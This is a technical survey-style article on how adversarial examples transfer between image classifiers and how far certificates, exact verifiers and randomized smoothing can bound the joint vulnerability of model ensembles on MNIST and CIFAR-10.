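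One explanation for transfer is that these networks behave almost linearly. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. If an attacker changes all 784 pixels by 0.25, raising those with positive weights and lowering those with negative weights, the total rises by 196 times the average absolute weight. Each change is modest, but they all push the total in the same direction. Models that learned similar weights from similar data will respond to the same perturbation and tend to make the same mistake.

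To test this, they took examples that had fooled a maxout network and showed them to a linear classifier and to a radial basis function (RBF) network, which scores an image by its closeness to learned templates. When the second model also erred, it chose the maxout network's wrong digit 84.6% of the time for the linear classifier and 54.3% for the RBF network. Across all the examples, including those the second model got right, the figures were 54.6% and 16.0%. Dividing these figures by the first pair gives transfer rates of about 65% to the linear classifier and 29% to the RBF network. A system that accepts an answer only when both models agree would therefore accept most of the mistakes shared by the maxout and linear models, but only about half of those shared by the maxout and RBF networks.

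Goodfellow and colleagues also trained a maxout network on adversarial examples, a method called adversarial training. FGSM examples made against this network fooled it 17.9% of the time, compared with 19.6% for those made against an ordinary network. An attacker who knows the target should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so the 17.9% figure must understate the network's vulnerability.

### Counting the directions that fool two networks

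In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) tried to measure how much the vulnerable regions of two models overlap around the same image. They counted mutually orthogonal directions in which a perturbation fools both models. One such perturbation could be an accident, but if many different ones fool both models, the regions must overlap widely.

Let $g$ be the gradient of the loss at an image, and suppose the loss must rise by γ before the model errs. To a first approximation, a perturbation $r$ raises the loss by the dot product $g \cdot r$. Tramèr and colleagues look for the largest set of orthogonal perturbations $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each with an ℓ2 size of at most ε, for which $g \cdot r_i \ge \gamma$. A step of size ε straight along the gradient raises the loss by $\varepsilon\|g\|$, the most possible, so each direction has to achieve a fraction

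$$\alpha = \frac{\gamma}{\varepsilon\,\|g\|}$$

of that maximum. (The paper prints the reciprocal, apparently by mistake, since α can't exceed 1.) Their lemma gives the largest possible number of directions in an input space of $d$ dimensions:

$$k = \min\left(\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\alpha^2} \right\rfloor,\ d\right)$$

The upper limit on $k$ follows from Pythagoras's theorem. The squared components of the gradient $g$ along $k$ orthogonal directions can't add up to more than $\|g\|^2$. Each component is at least $\alpha\|g\|$, so $k \le 1/\alpha^2$. Reaching this limit requires spacing the directions evenly around the gradient, as the three edges at the corner of a cube surround its diagonal. If each direction needs to be only a fifth as effective as the gradient, there can be up to 25 of them.

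The true γ is unknown, so the researchers tried several values for each image and kept the set in which the most perturbations actually fooled the source. They then tested those perturbations on the target. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, they obtained these averages:

| | Two fully connected networks | Two convolutional networks |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonal directions that fool the source | 44.28 | 15.18 |
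| Of these, directions that also fool the target | 24.87 | 2.24 |
| Random perturbations in the spanned space that fool the source | 99% | 80% |
| Random perturbations in the spanned space that fool the target | 89% | 63% |

The paper's estimate of about 25 dimensions for the adversarial subspace comes from one pair of fully connected networks. For the convolutional pair the count was about 2, and only 15% of the source's directions transferred, compared with 56% for the fully connected pair. The abstract gives the figure of about 25, and later authors have repeated it. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years* (2024), a survey, describes the subspace as a 25-dimensional space on MNIST.

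The count also depends on the search method. Another method, which looked for perturbations only within the region where the source model is exactly linear, found an average of 2.58 directions on fully connected networks, of which an average of 0.45 transferred.

The number of directions depends even more on the budget, ε. Because α is inversely proportional to ε, the lemma's limit grows with the square of the budget. If the first-order approximation held throughout, halving the budget from 5 to 2.5 would reduce 44 directions to 11.

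A budget of 5 is large. It can turn 25 pixels from black to white or change all 784 by 0.18 each, and it is nearly four times the 1.3 that Perdomo and Singer allowed. The logistic regression model of Tramèr and colleagues changed its prediction after a distance of about 4 along the straight line from a test image to the nearest image of a different digit. Perturbations of size 5 are plainly visible, though people can often still read the digit.

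### What newer measurements do to the count

*The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) found a flaw in the method. After adding a perturbation, Tramèr and colleagues clipped any pixel outside the permitted range from 0 to 1. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so clipping removes much of the perturbation and changes its direction. Paiton and colleagues repeated the construction for 100 test images and found that no pair of the clipped perturbations was still orthogonal.

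The 44 and 25 are therefore not counts of orthogonal directions. Vectors that aren't orthogonal can still span a space of the same dimension, so the flaw doesn't prove that the true dimension is smaller. It also doesn't affect the evidence for joint vulnerability, since an image that fools both networks counts as evidence whether or not it was clipped.

Paiton and colleagues searched for orthogonal perturbations that stay within the pixel range without clipping. For each image, their optimiser first finds the shortest perturbation that causes an error, then the shortest one orthogonal to it, and so on. On MNIST it found fewer than 30 directions for more than 95% of the 500 test images. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it reached the researchers' limit of 50 for every image tested.

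Their results also depend on the perturbation budget. Perturbations of ℓ2 size 2 or less along the first direction reduced an ordinary MNIST network's accuracy to 1.8%. Along the fifth direction, the network was still 84% accurate at size 2 but only 15% accurate at size 4. These accuracies are for individual networks, and nobody appears to have repeated the transfer count with perturbations that remain orthogonal.

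A few dimensions can still account for most of an adversarial perturbation's effect. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) identified seven dimensions of a 784-dimensional input to which a network responds strongly. Removing the part of each adversarial perturbation that lay in those seven dimensions removed about two thirds of its effect, while removing seven random dimensions did almost nothing. This is compatible with a count of 25 directions, because a direction only a fifth as effective as the gradient still counts if the perturbation budget is large enough.

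### The distance between two decision boundaries

A decision boundary is the surface where a model's answer changes. If two models' boundaries lie close together, a perturbation that goes a little beyond one will usually cross the other. Tramèr and colleagues measured the distance between boundaries by moving away from each test image in a straight line, in steps of 0.05, and noting where each model changed its answer.

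Researchers tested a pair of neural networks, a source and a target, by moving inputs in the direction of an adversarial example made against the source. The source changed its answer after an average distance of 1.64, and the average gap between the two networks' decision boundaries was 0.32. With an adversarially trained target, the gap grew to 0.63. Even then, the two distances total 2.27, less than half of the perturbation budget of 5, so a typical perturbation goes past both boundaries. This also explains why Szegedy and colleagues could increase transfer so sharply by enlarging their perturbations.

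The boundaries were also close together in random directions and in the direction of real images of other digits. For most pairs of models among logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network, the gap between the boundaries was smaller than the distance from the image to the nearer one. The main exception was when the support vector machine was the source, where the gaps in the adversarial direction were much larger. These figures are all averages, so they don't show how many images have a single perturbation that crosses both boundaries.

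Adversarial training can move a model's boundary considerably. Paiton and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network was still 69% accurate at an ℓ2 size of 2 along the most damaging direction found, where the ordinary network was 1.8% accurate. Tramèr and colleagues had concluded that adversarial training barely moves the boundary and mainly spoils the gradients that attackers use, which may have been true of the training methods they had in mind.

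### One shift that fools several kinds of model

An attacker may not need a source model. Tramèr and colleagues trained four models to tell 3s from 7s. They calculated the average 3 and the average 7, and moved every test image by an ℓ2 distance of 4 in the direction from its class's average towards the other's. The perturbation is the same for every 3 and uses no information about any model. A faint trace of the other digit appears in some images, but people can still read them easily.

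| Model | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Fully connected network | 99.3% | 43% |
| Convolutional network | 99.9% | 76% |

All four models classified the same shifted images, so these figures limit how often they could have failed together. The linear model was wrong on 61% of the images and the fully connected network on 57%. These add up to 118%, so both must have been wrong on at least 18% of the images. With only two classes, they gave the same wrong answer whenever both were wrong. All four models failed together on at most 24%, the convolutional network's error rate. That limit applies only to this shift, and a joint attack with the same budget could fool all four more often.

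Tramèr and colleagues used an ℓ∞ version of the shift on all ten digits, with a budget of 0.3. Accuracy fell to between 2% for the linear model and 66% for the convolutional network.

The shift works because the difference between the two averages is useful for classification, so an accurate model is likely to rely on it. Tramèr and colleagues argue that the shift carries over to a more complex model if that model's internal features preserve the shift's direction. By their test, the quadratic model and the fully connected network preserved it, but the convolutional network did not.

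*Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) supports the idea that transfer depends on what models share. It compared perturbations of input images with perturbations of a network's internal representation, the list of numbers the network computes from an image. Both kinds fooled the networks under attack, but only the input perturbations transferred to other networks. All the classifiers receive the same pixels, but each represents them differently internally. Two random directions in a space of $H$ dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi H)}$, or 0.035 for $H = 512$. A direction that matters inside one network will therefore usually have little effect inside another, unless training happens to align them.

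### Vulnerable models without transfer

Tramèr and colleagues also built a dataset on which transfer fails. They began with a linear and a quadratic classifier, each of which told 3s from 7s with more than 98% accuracy. Adversarial examples with perturbations of ℓ2 size 4 transferred between the two more than 60% of the time.

They then let pixels take negative as well as positive values, and added a pattern to two pixels at the centre of each image. The two pixels have opposite signs in every 3 and the same sign in every 7. The product of their values therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but neither value does on its own. This is the logical function XOR ("exclusive or"). A linear model cannot use the product because it only adds up weighted pixels, but a quadratic model can because it also multiplies pairs of pixels.

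Both models were still easy to fool after retraining on these images. The linear model failed on ordinary adversarial examples, which exploit the shape of the digit, and the quadratic model failed when the attacker changed the centre pixels so that their product changed sign. Neither perturbation fooled the other model.

An attacker who adds the two perturbations together fools both models. The models can therefore have a transfer rate near zero in both directions and still be jointly vulnerable on nearly every image, if the combined perturbation fits the budget. The sum may be only slightly larger than the larger perturbation. Suppose the two change different pixels. If their ℓ2 sizes are 4 and 2, their sum has an ℓ2 size of √(4² + 2²), or about 4.5. Under ℓ∞, the sum is no larger than the larger of the two.

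The pattern is artificial, and Tramèr and colleagues don't know of a real dataset that behaves this way. But it disproves the general claim that two accurate, vulnerable models must share adversarial examples. Like Perdomo and Singer's five linear classifiers, it also rules out using a low transfer rate as evidence of low joint vulnerability.

### How filtering changes a transfer rate

Researchers calculate transfer rates from different sets of images. Szegedy and colleagues counted every image that the target model got wrong. Tramèr and colleagues kept an image only if both models had classified the original correctly and the altered version had fooled the source model.

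Excluding images that the second model already misclassified can reduce the measured transfer rate to almost zero. In the table from Szegedy and colleagues, the strongly penalised linear model misclassified 23.8% of the 200-unit network's adversarial examples, but it also misclassified 21.2% of unaltered images. If it still misclassified all of those after the attack, the perturbation caused new errors on only 2.6% of the images. The transfer rate among images it originally classified correctly would then be 2.6 / 78.8, or about 3%.

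Counting only the images that fool the source model measures how often successful adversarial examples transfer, but it hides how often the attack succeeded on the source. An attack that fools the source on 10% of images and transfers 90% of the time fools both models on only 9% of images, while one that fools the source on every image and transfers 30% of the time fools both on 30%.

A stricter filter also changes which images remain. In *Enhancing Resilience of Deep Learning Networks by Means of Transferable Adversaries*, Seiler, Trautmann and Kerschke (2020) trained six copies of a network on photographs. They attacked one, three or five copies at once, kept only the images that fooled every copy they attacked, and showed these to the sixth, which classified 23.8%, 4.1% and 0.9% of them correctly.

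Attacking more networks probably produces perturbations that transfer better, but the experiment changed the attack and the filter together, and an image that has already fooled five networks may be easy to attack. The kept images were unusual in that the sixth network correctly classified 90% to 97% of their unaltered versions, compared with 73% of all validation images. Separating the two effects would require running all three attacks on the same fixed set of images.

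### Models trained on transformed digits

Some engineers have tried to defend against adversarial images by making models differ, showing each one a different version of the images. Liao, Fang and colleagues (2020) tested this defence on MNIST in *Where Does the Robustness Come from?* They trained one convolutional network on the original images and 14 others on flipped, rotated or shifted versions. These transformations are reversible, so an attacker can convert a perturbation of a transformed image into a perturbation of the original.

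Four attacks generated the adversarial examples against the untransformed model. FGSM and PGD used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, while the Carlini–Wagner attack (C&W) and DeepFool look for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. The last column of the table gives the number of successes on the source model multiplied by the average transfer rate, as a share of the 5,000 test images.

| Attack | Images that fooled the source | Average transfer rate to the 14 others | Share of all images that fooled source and target |
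|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 3,538 | 49.53% | 35.0% |
| PGD | 4,971 | 65.88% | 65.5% |
| C&W | 2,303 | 7.97% | 3.7% |
| DeepFool | 4,844 | 2.31% | 2.2% |

The same models thus had a transfer rate of 2% or 66%, depending on the attack. DeepFool stops almost exactly at the source model's decision boundary, and Liao and colleagues set it to overshoot by only a millionth of the perturbation's length. PGD uses its perturbation budget to push the image well past the boundary. PGD also fooled the source model on more images than FGSM did, so the gap between them grew from 16 percentage points in transfer rate to 30 in the share of all images.

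Flips and quarter turns unsurprisingly did little to stop transfer. They only rearrange the pixels, and flipping the filters of a convolutional network for upright digits makes it an equally good network for flipped ones. Training on flipped images is therefore much like training again from new random weights.

How often the examples transferred also depended on which model they were made against. PGD examples made against the model trained on digits shifted to the top left fooled the other models 76.84% of the time on average, compared with 47.85% for those made against the model trained on digits shifted to the bottom right.

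Liao and colleagues then combined the 14 transformed models by majority vote. PGD examples made against the untransformed model, which wasn't part of the ensemble, cut the ensemble's accuracy from 99.7% to 33.2%. Examples made against the top-left model cut it to 16.7%. Ensembles built from irreversible transformations, such as blurring or compression, did somewhat better, with about 50% accuracy on the PGD examples however many models they contained. But those examples were made against the untransformed model alone, and an attack designed for these ensembles might lower their accuracy further.

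In these tests, the majority vote remained at least 99% accurate whichever single model DeepFool targeted. Liao and colleagues then computed a perturbation for each model that still answered correctly, merged these into one, and repeated this until every model had failed or the perturbation reached 30% of the image's ℓ2 norm. The majority vote's accuracy fell to 15.7% with DeepFool as the basic attack and to 62.2% with C&W. Nearly all the C&W percentages are multiples of 1/98, however, which suggests a test on only about 100 images.

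The merged perturbations could be about twice as large as DeepFool's perturbations for single models, which accounts for some of the drop in accuracy. But they were only half as large as the PGD perturbations made against the top-left model, and both left the ensemble with about the same accuracy.

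## Proving that no single input fools every model

Attacks give only a lower bound on joint vulnerability. The upper bound comes from certificates, which researchers first developed for single models. Jonas and Evans were among the first to extend them to ensembles, and their results give an upper bound on how often one altered digit could fool up to ten networks at once.

### What each certificate promises

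Jonas and Evans consider three ways to combine models, each with its own definition of robustness. In the table, $x$ is an image and $x'$ is any image within ε of it.

| Rule | The ensemble's answer | Robust around $x$ if |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimity | The digit that all models choose, otherwise none | no $x'$ makes all models choose the same wrong digit |
| Majority | The digit that more than half choose, otherwise none | no $x'$ makes more than half choose the same wrong digit |
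| Averaging | The digit with the highest average score | the correct digit has the highest average score at every $x'$ |

Unanimity robustness is a weak guarantee, because an ensemble still counts as robust when all its models are wrong but disagree. Joint vulnerability, which counts wrong answers whether or not they match, may therefore be higher than a unanimity certificate suggests. An attacker can also make the ensemble reject a legitimate image by fooling just one model.

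### A proof for the average also covers unanimity

The simplest method is to certify each member separately. One robust member is enough if the vote must be unanimous, but majority voting needs more than half of them to be robust. This method misses images where every member can be fooled by some nearby input, but not by the same one.

Jonas and Evans found a way to cover some of those images. They proved that if the averaged ensemble is robust around an image, the same models are also unanimity-robust there. The proof is short. Let $Z_i(x')_j$ be the score that model $i$ gives to digit $j$, and let $t$ be the correct digit. Suppose that some $x'$ did make all $n$ models choose the same wrong digit $u$. Each model would then score $u$ at least as high as $t$:

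$$Z_i(x')_u \ge Z_i(x')_t \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n$$

Adding up these inequalities and dividing by $n$ gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i(x')_u \;\ge\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} Z_i(x')_t$$

The average would then score $u$ at least as high as $t$. But a certificate for the average proves that it scores $t$ strictly higher than $u$ at every $x'$ within the budget, so no such $x'$ exists.

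Jonas and Evans argue in the other direction that if $t$ has a higher total score than $u$, at least one model must score $t$ above $u$. Their theorem holds, but the argument doesn't justify their calling that model robust, because the model that gets the answer right may change from one altered image to the next.

The converse is false. One model may be right at every $x'$ while another gives a wrong digit such a high score that the average is wrong. The first model is then enough for a unanimity certificate, but the average cannot be certified. Jonas and Evans describe the averaging certificate as the less strict of the two methods, but neither method certifies every image the other does. Counting an image as certified when either method succeeds would give the best result.

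The proof also works for weighted averages, as long as no weight is negative and at least one is positive. The weights can differ from one wrong digit $u$ to another, since the proof treats each $u$ separately. Putting all the weight on one model gives the member-by-member certificate.

No such theorem holds for majority voting. Suppose three of five models give the correct digit a score of 4 and a wrong digit a score of 5, while the other two give the correct digit 9 and the wrong one 1. The correct digit then averages 6 and the wrong one 3.4, so the averaged ensemble is right even though the majority vote is wrong.

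### Exact proofs and relaxed ones

A certifier has to cover every input within the budget at once. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) showed how to do this exactly for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input $z$ if $z$ is positive and 0 otherwise.

Their program first finds a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ for each unit's input over the whole budget. If $u \le 0$, the unit always outputs 0, and if $l \ge 0$, it always passes its input on unchanged. Only a unit whose range crosses zero can do either, and it gets a variable $a$ that must be 0 or 1:

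$$y \ge z, \qquad y \ge 0, \qquad y \le u\,a, \qquad y \le z - l(1-a), \qquad a \in \{0, 1\}$$

Setting $a = 0$ forces the output $y$ to be 0, and setting $a = 1$ forces it to equal $z$. The network becomes a mixed-integer program, a list of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver then searches for an input that gives a wrong digit a higher score than the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds such an input or proves that none exists.

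Each undecided unit can double the number of cases, so the running time depends more on those units than on the network's size. Tjeng and colleagues compared two networks with the same 4,804 units at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The one trained to be easy to certify had 121 undecided units on average, and the solver took 3.5 seconds per image. The one trained on adversarial examples had 546, and the solver took 136 seconds.

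A convex relaxation avoids this search by letting $a$ take any value between 0 and 1. The problem becomes much easier, but the constraints now also allow outputs that the network can never produce. For a unit with inputs from −1 to 1, the true output at $z = 0$ is 0, but the relaxed constraints allow anything up to 0.5. Suppose that the correct digit's lead over a wrong one is

$$0.3 - \big(\max(z, 0) - \max(-z, 0) - z\big)$$

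The expression in parentheses is always zero, so the lead is always 0.3 and the wrong digit never wins. But the relaxation treats the two units separately, which allows the expression to reach 0.5. Its lower bound for the lead is then −0.2, so the certifier can't prove that the image is safe, even though it is.

How much this matters depends on the network. Tjeng and colleagues compared three estimates of the share of MNIST test images that can be changed slightly to fool a network. The relaxed estimates come from Eric Wong and Zico Kolter's method, which Jonas and Evans later used for their ensembles.

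| Network and ℓ∞ budget | Attack (PGD) | Exact verification | Relaxed certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller network, 0.1 | at least 4.11% | 4.38% | at most 5.82% |
| Smaller network, 0.3 | at least 22.70% | 25.79% | at most 35.03% |
| Larger network, 0.3 | at least 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | at most 41.98% |

At a budget of 0.3, the larger network is slightly more robust than the smaller one, but its relaxed certificate is clearly worse. Relaxed certificates can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order.

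### How far exact proofs reach with several models

Jonas and Evans tried exact verification on a pair of very small networks, with two and three fully connected layers. They trained one to resist attacks on even digits and the other to resist attacks on odd digits. Neither was really robust, with robust accuracies of 23% and 28% at an ℓ∞ budget of only 0.02. For 100 test images, the researchers looked for the smallest total pixel change (the ℓ1 norm) that would cause an error. At every distance, the solver certified more images for the averaged pair than for either network alone.

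They then gave up on exact verification because it was too slow for larger networks. Size may not have been the only obstacle, because their two networks were trained on adversarial examples, and such training also made verification slow for Tjeng and colleagues.

Amir and colleagues got further by checking pairs of small networks exactly. They divided ten networks of the same design into two groups of five and published the counts for each group. The table converts these counts into the share of the 200 images of zeros for which the verifier found an input that fooled both networks in a pair, averaged over the ten pairs in each group.

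| ℓ∞ budget | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 0.05% |
| 0.02 | 9.9% | 2.4% |
| 0.03 | 32.6% | 9.1% |
| 0.04 | 60.0% | 23.3% |
| 0.05 | 77.9% | 41.4% |
| 0.06 | 87.2% | 59.3% |

At a budget of 0.04, pairs in the first group were jointly vulnerable more than twice as often as pairs in the second, even though the researchers had trained all ten networks in the same way and assigned them to groups arbitrarily. The joint vulnerability rate of one trained pair is therefore a poor guide to the rate for another pair with the same design.

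These shares, including the 31% across all pairs and budgets, are lower bounds. To save time, Amir and colleagues checked only the wrong digit that had scored second highest on the original image. Every input the verifier found does fool both networks, but when it found none, an input might still have fooled both into choosing other digits.

For an ensemble of five, 35% of the queries had not finished after 24 hours, but pair counts can still help engineers choose members. When Amir and colleagues swapped a network that often failed on the same inputs as others for one that rarely did, the averaged ensemble became more robust on 200 random test images, which included digits other than zero.

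Verifiers have improved since. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes that year's competition, which had eight teams and 25 benchmarks. One verifier, α,β-CROWN, won every year from 2021 to 2025. It starts with relaxed bounds that are quick to compute, and splits the problem into cases only where those bounds are too loose. An averaged ensemble is itself one large network, so a tool like this could in principle verify it directly.

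### Training specialists for chosen digits

For their main experiments, Jonas and Evans used cost-sensitive training to produce models that were robust in different ways. This training uses a 10 × 10 table of zeros and ones. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is 1 if training should prevent an attacker from turning an $i$ into a $j$, and 0 if that change doesn't matter. Filling the whole table with ones gives ordinary robust training. Filling only the row for 3 with ones gives a specialist that should still recognise an altered 3 but may misread other altered digits. Every specialist learns to classify all ten digits.

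All the models had two convolutional and three fully connected layers and were trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. In one pair of models, one specialised in even digits and the other in odd digits. In another pair, the researchers grouped digits that an attacker could easily turn into one another, with 2, 3, 5, 6 and 8 in one group and the rest in the other. In ensembles of five, each model specialised in two digits, which were either similar or five apart (0 with 5, 1 with 6, and so on), and in ensembles of ten, each specialised in one.

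To certify the average, Jonas and Evans rewrote the convolutional layers as fully connected ones, placed the networks side by side and added a final layer that averages their scores. The relaxed certifier could then treat the ensemble as a single network.

The table shows the results at a budget of 0.1. The "member by member" figures appear to come from certifying each model separately. The upper bound is 100% minus the averaging certificate, except in the first row, where it is 100% minus the single model's certificate. The lower bound is the share of unaltered test images for which all members gave the same wrong answer.

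| Models | Certified member by member | Certified through the average | One input draws the same wrong answer from all | Unaltered images rejected under unanimity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 72.7% | – | 5.0–27.3% | – |
| Two: even and odd | 74.7% | 75.9% | 1.3–24.1% | 5.0% |
| Two: similar digits | 77.3% | 78.1% | 1.5–21.9% | 6.0% |
| Five: digits five apart | 84.1% | 85.3% | 0.3–14.7% | 8.1% |
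| Five: similar digits | 83.8% | 84.3% | 0.7–15.7% | 7.1% |
| Ten: one digit each | 85.4% | 85.6% | 0.1–14.4% | 9.7% |

The upper bound falls from 27.3% for one model to 14.4% for ten, but the ten-model ensemble gives no answer on almost a tenth of ordinary images. All ten models gave the same wrong answer on only one of about 1,000 test images, a 6 that they classified as a 1.

The true figure for the ten models could be anywhere between 0.1% and 14.4%. Jonas and Evans report no attack on these ensembles, so the lower bounds count only errors that occur without one. A joint attack on the same models would probably raise these bounds, and it would show whether the ensembles are less vulnerable or only easier to certify.

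The upper bounds in the table apply only when all the models give the same wrong answer. The member-by-member figures bound joint vulnerability for any wrong answers, because they show that at least one model stays right. For the ten models, joint vulnerability is at most 14.6% by this measure.

### Where the improvement comes from

Combining the models contributes little to the ten-model result. The specialist for 3s had a certificate for 84.2% of the 3s but only 8.5% of all test images. About a tenth of the test images are 3s, so nearly all of its certificates were for 3s. If the other nine specialists behave similarly, only the specialist for an image's true digit is likely to be robust on that image. Under unanimity, one robust member is enough to prevent an attack from fooling the ensemble.

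The joint proof through the average adds little to this, raising the certified share by 0.2 percentage points for the ten models and by 0.5 to 1.2 points for the other ensembles. These gains are the experiment's only direct evidence that some models' weak spots do not overlap.

Specialisation also explains why Jonas and Evans could certify almost no images for majority voting in ensembles of five. A majority certificate needs three members that are robust for an image, and these ensembles usually had only one. The specialist for 0s and 5s, for example, had certificates for 16.7% of all images, and five models at that rate would average about 0.84 certificates per image. The near-zero result doesn't mean that an attacker could usually fool a majority, because certifying members separately can't detect cases where different models fail on different inputs.

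Jonas and Evans also trained models to resist changes *into* certain digits. These did much worse. With one model resisting changes into even digits and the other into odd ones, they could certify only 35.6% of images. But their certificate suited this pair poorly. Any wrong answer the two models share is either even or odd, and one of the models is trained to resist it. It would therefore be enough to prove that the first model can't be pushed into a wrong even digit and that the second can't be pushed into a wrong odd one. The second model had such a proof for 86.5% of images. If the first did equally well, both would have one for at least 73% of images, about twice the published share.

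The ensembles also had two, five or ten times as many parameters as the single model, and Jonas and Evans didn't test a single network of comparable size. Size alone may not help much, because in another set of certified MNIST networks, described below, a large network had a certificate for 95.55% of images at the same budget and a small one for 94.94%.

Those figures also show that the 72.7% baseline is weak. The smaller network of Tjeng and colleagues, certified by the same kind of relaxation at the same budget, had already reached 94.2%. Any ensemble that includes that network has a joint vulnerability of at most 5.8%, less than half the bound for the ten specialists. In the benchmark *CTBENCH* (2024), single networks trained with six different methods did better still, with certificates for 98.2% to 98.5% of test images at a budget of 0.1. For the best of them, an attack found adversarial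 examples near 1.42% of the images and 1.48% had no certificate, so the true vulnerability lies between those two values.

The same benchmark also shows that a low certified share may be weak evidence of vulnerability. A network trained on adversarial examples kept 98.97% accuracy under attack, but the verifier couldn't certify any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. Based on the attack, the network's vulnerability could be as low as about 1%, but the certificates rule out almost no higher rate. The difference between 72.7% and 85.6% for Jonas and Evans could likewise come partly from networks that are easier to certify.

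At larger budgets, even the best single networks still leave some inputs without a proof of robustness. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) found that several leading training methods gave nearly the same results on MNIST at a budget of 0.3, and concluded that this family of methods had probably reached its limit in that setting.

The 0.3-point gain in certified share from five models to ten amounts to three of the 1,000 images, well within the standard error of about 1.1 percentage points for a share of 85.6%. Retraining the models could change the share by more, but Jonas and Evans don't report results from repeated training runs. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten MNIST networks that differed only in their random seeds. All were about 99.5% accurate, but at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.007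 their certified shares averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. These were ordinary networks, tested near the budget at which they begin to fail, and networks trained for robustness may vary much less.

They warn that MNIST is a simple dataset that "may not be representative of typical tasks", and that their methods so far work only on tiny models.

### When one robust member is not enough

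A certificate is valid only for the combination rule it covers. A cascade runs several models in a fixed order, each with its own certifier. It returns the answer of the first model that can certify its prediction, or the last model's answer if none can. Mangal, Wang and colleagues (2022) proved in *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* that one member's certificate is not enough to certify the cascade's answer, although earlier researchers had treated it as enough.

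The counterexample needs only two models. On an image of a 3, the first model can't certify its answer, so the cascade moves on to the second, which correctly certifies a 3. On a slightly altered image, the second model still predicts 3, as its certificate guarantees. But the first model now certifies an 8, and the cascade returns that answer because that model comes first. Both models' certificates are valid, yet a small change to the image has changed the cascade's answer.

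Mangal and colleagues built an attack on this flaw and tested it on published cascades. One MNIST cascade was supposedly certified correct on 96.33% of test images at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1. The attack found adversarial examples for 88.71% of those images, and only 11.17% of all test images remained correct under attack. The cascade's best single model had valid certificates for 95.54%, so adding the other models made the system far less robust. The drop was smaller on CIFAR-10's colour photographs, from a supposed 56.65% to 50.13% at a budget of 2/255.

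The way the MNIST cascades were built helps explain their collapse. Each later model was trained only on the images that earlier ones couldn't certify, and was unreliable on all others. In one cascade, an ordinary vote among the six members classified only 61.68% of unaltered images correctly.

The invalid cascade figures can still be used to bound how often one input fools every model, even when the models' wrong answers may differ, because no perturbation of an image can fool them all if at least one is provably robust on that image.

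Mangal and colleagues also built ensembles of three networks, each trained separately on the full training set. The table uses their figures for three of these ensembles. Their voting certificate requires at least two members to certify the same answer, while the next column gives results when one is enough.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ budget | Best single network | Voting certificate | At least one member certified and right | Joint vulnerability at most |
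|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 95.61% | 95.56% | 97.07% | 2.9% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 56.21% | 55.24% | 66.09% | 33.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 46.43% | 43.48% | 55.49% | 44.5% |

Three networks that differ only by chance give a bound of 2.9% on MNIST, much tighter than the 14.4% for Jonas and Evans's ten specialists, mainly because each network is far more robust. The three networks' uncertified images overlap heavily. Each network lacked a certificate for at least 4.4% of images. If these failures had been independent and occurred at about that rate, all three networks would have lacked a certificate on about 0.01% of images instead of nearly 3%. But an attacker couldn't necessarily fool all three networks on the images where all three lacked a certificate.

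Voting gave no benefit in these tests. Mangal and colleagues explain that voting helps only if the models differ, but not too much. In their example, three models are each robust on 50 of 100 images. If exactly two of them are robust on each of 75 images, the vote is robust on all 75. Separately trained copies were too alike to produce this pattern, and specialists such as those of Jonas and Evans are too different.

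### Certifying a noisy average on larger images

Both exact and relaxed certifiers become slow or loose as networks grow. Randomized smoothing avoids this by treating the model as a black box. It runs the model on many copies of the input, each with different Gaussian noise added, and returns the most common answer. A small change to the input barely changes the distribution of noisy copies, so an answer that leads by a wide margin remains the most common.

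Sadig, Maleki and colleagues (2026), in *CEAR*, applied this method to ensembles of five networks. They trained the networks with different amounts of noise to make them less alike, then combined their output probabilities. One version averages them, giving more weight to networks with better certified accuracy on separate validation images. Another uses the geometric median, which limits the influence of a few unusual networks.

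Suppose that the combined model gives its most common answer with probability at least $p$ when the noise has standard deviation σ. No change with an ℓ2 size below

$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can then alter the smoothed answer, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and $p$ = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly, so the program estimates a lower limit from random samples. The guarantee therefore holds only with a chosen level of confidence, and the program gives no answer if the limit is 0.5 or less.

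The table compares the weighted version of CEAR with a single smoothed network and an earlier smoothed ensemble called SWEEN. Each number is the share of test images on which the smoothed model is correct and provably stays correct under any perturbation within the stated ℓ2 radius.

| Dataset and noise level | ℓ2 radius | Single network | SWEEN | CEAR, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 92% | 93% | 87% |
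| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 77% | 84% | 75% |
| MNIST, σ = 0.5 | 1.5 | 39% | 50% | 58% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 38% | 44% | 44% |
| CIFAR-10, σ = 0.5 | 1.0 | 15% | 20% | 23% |
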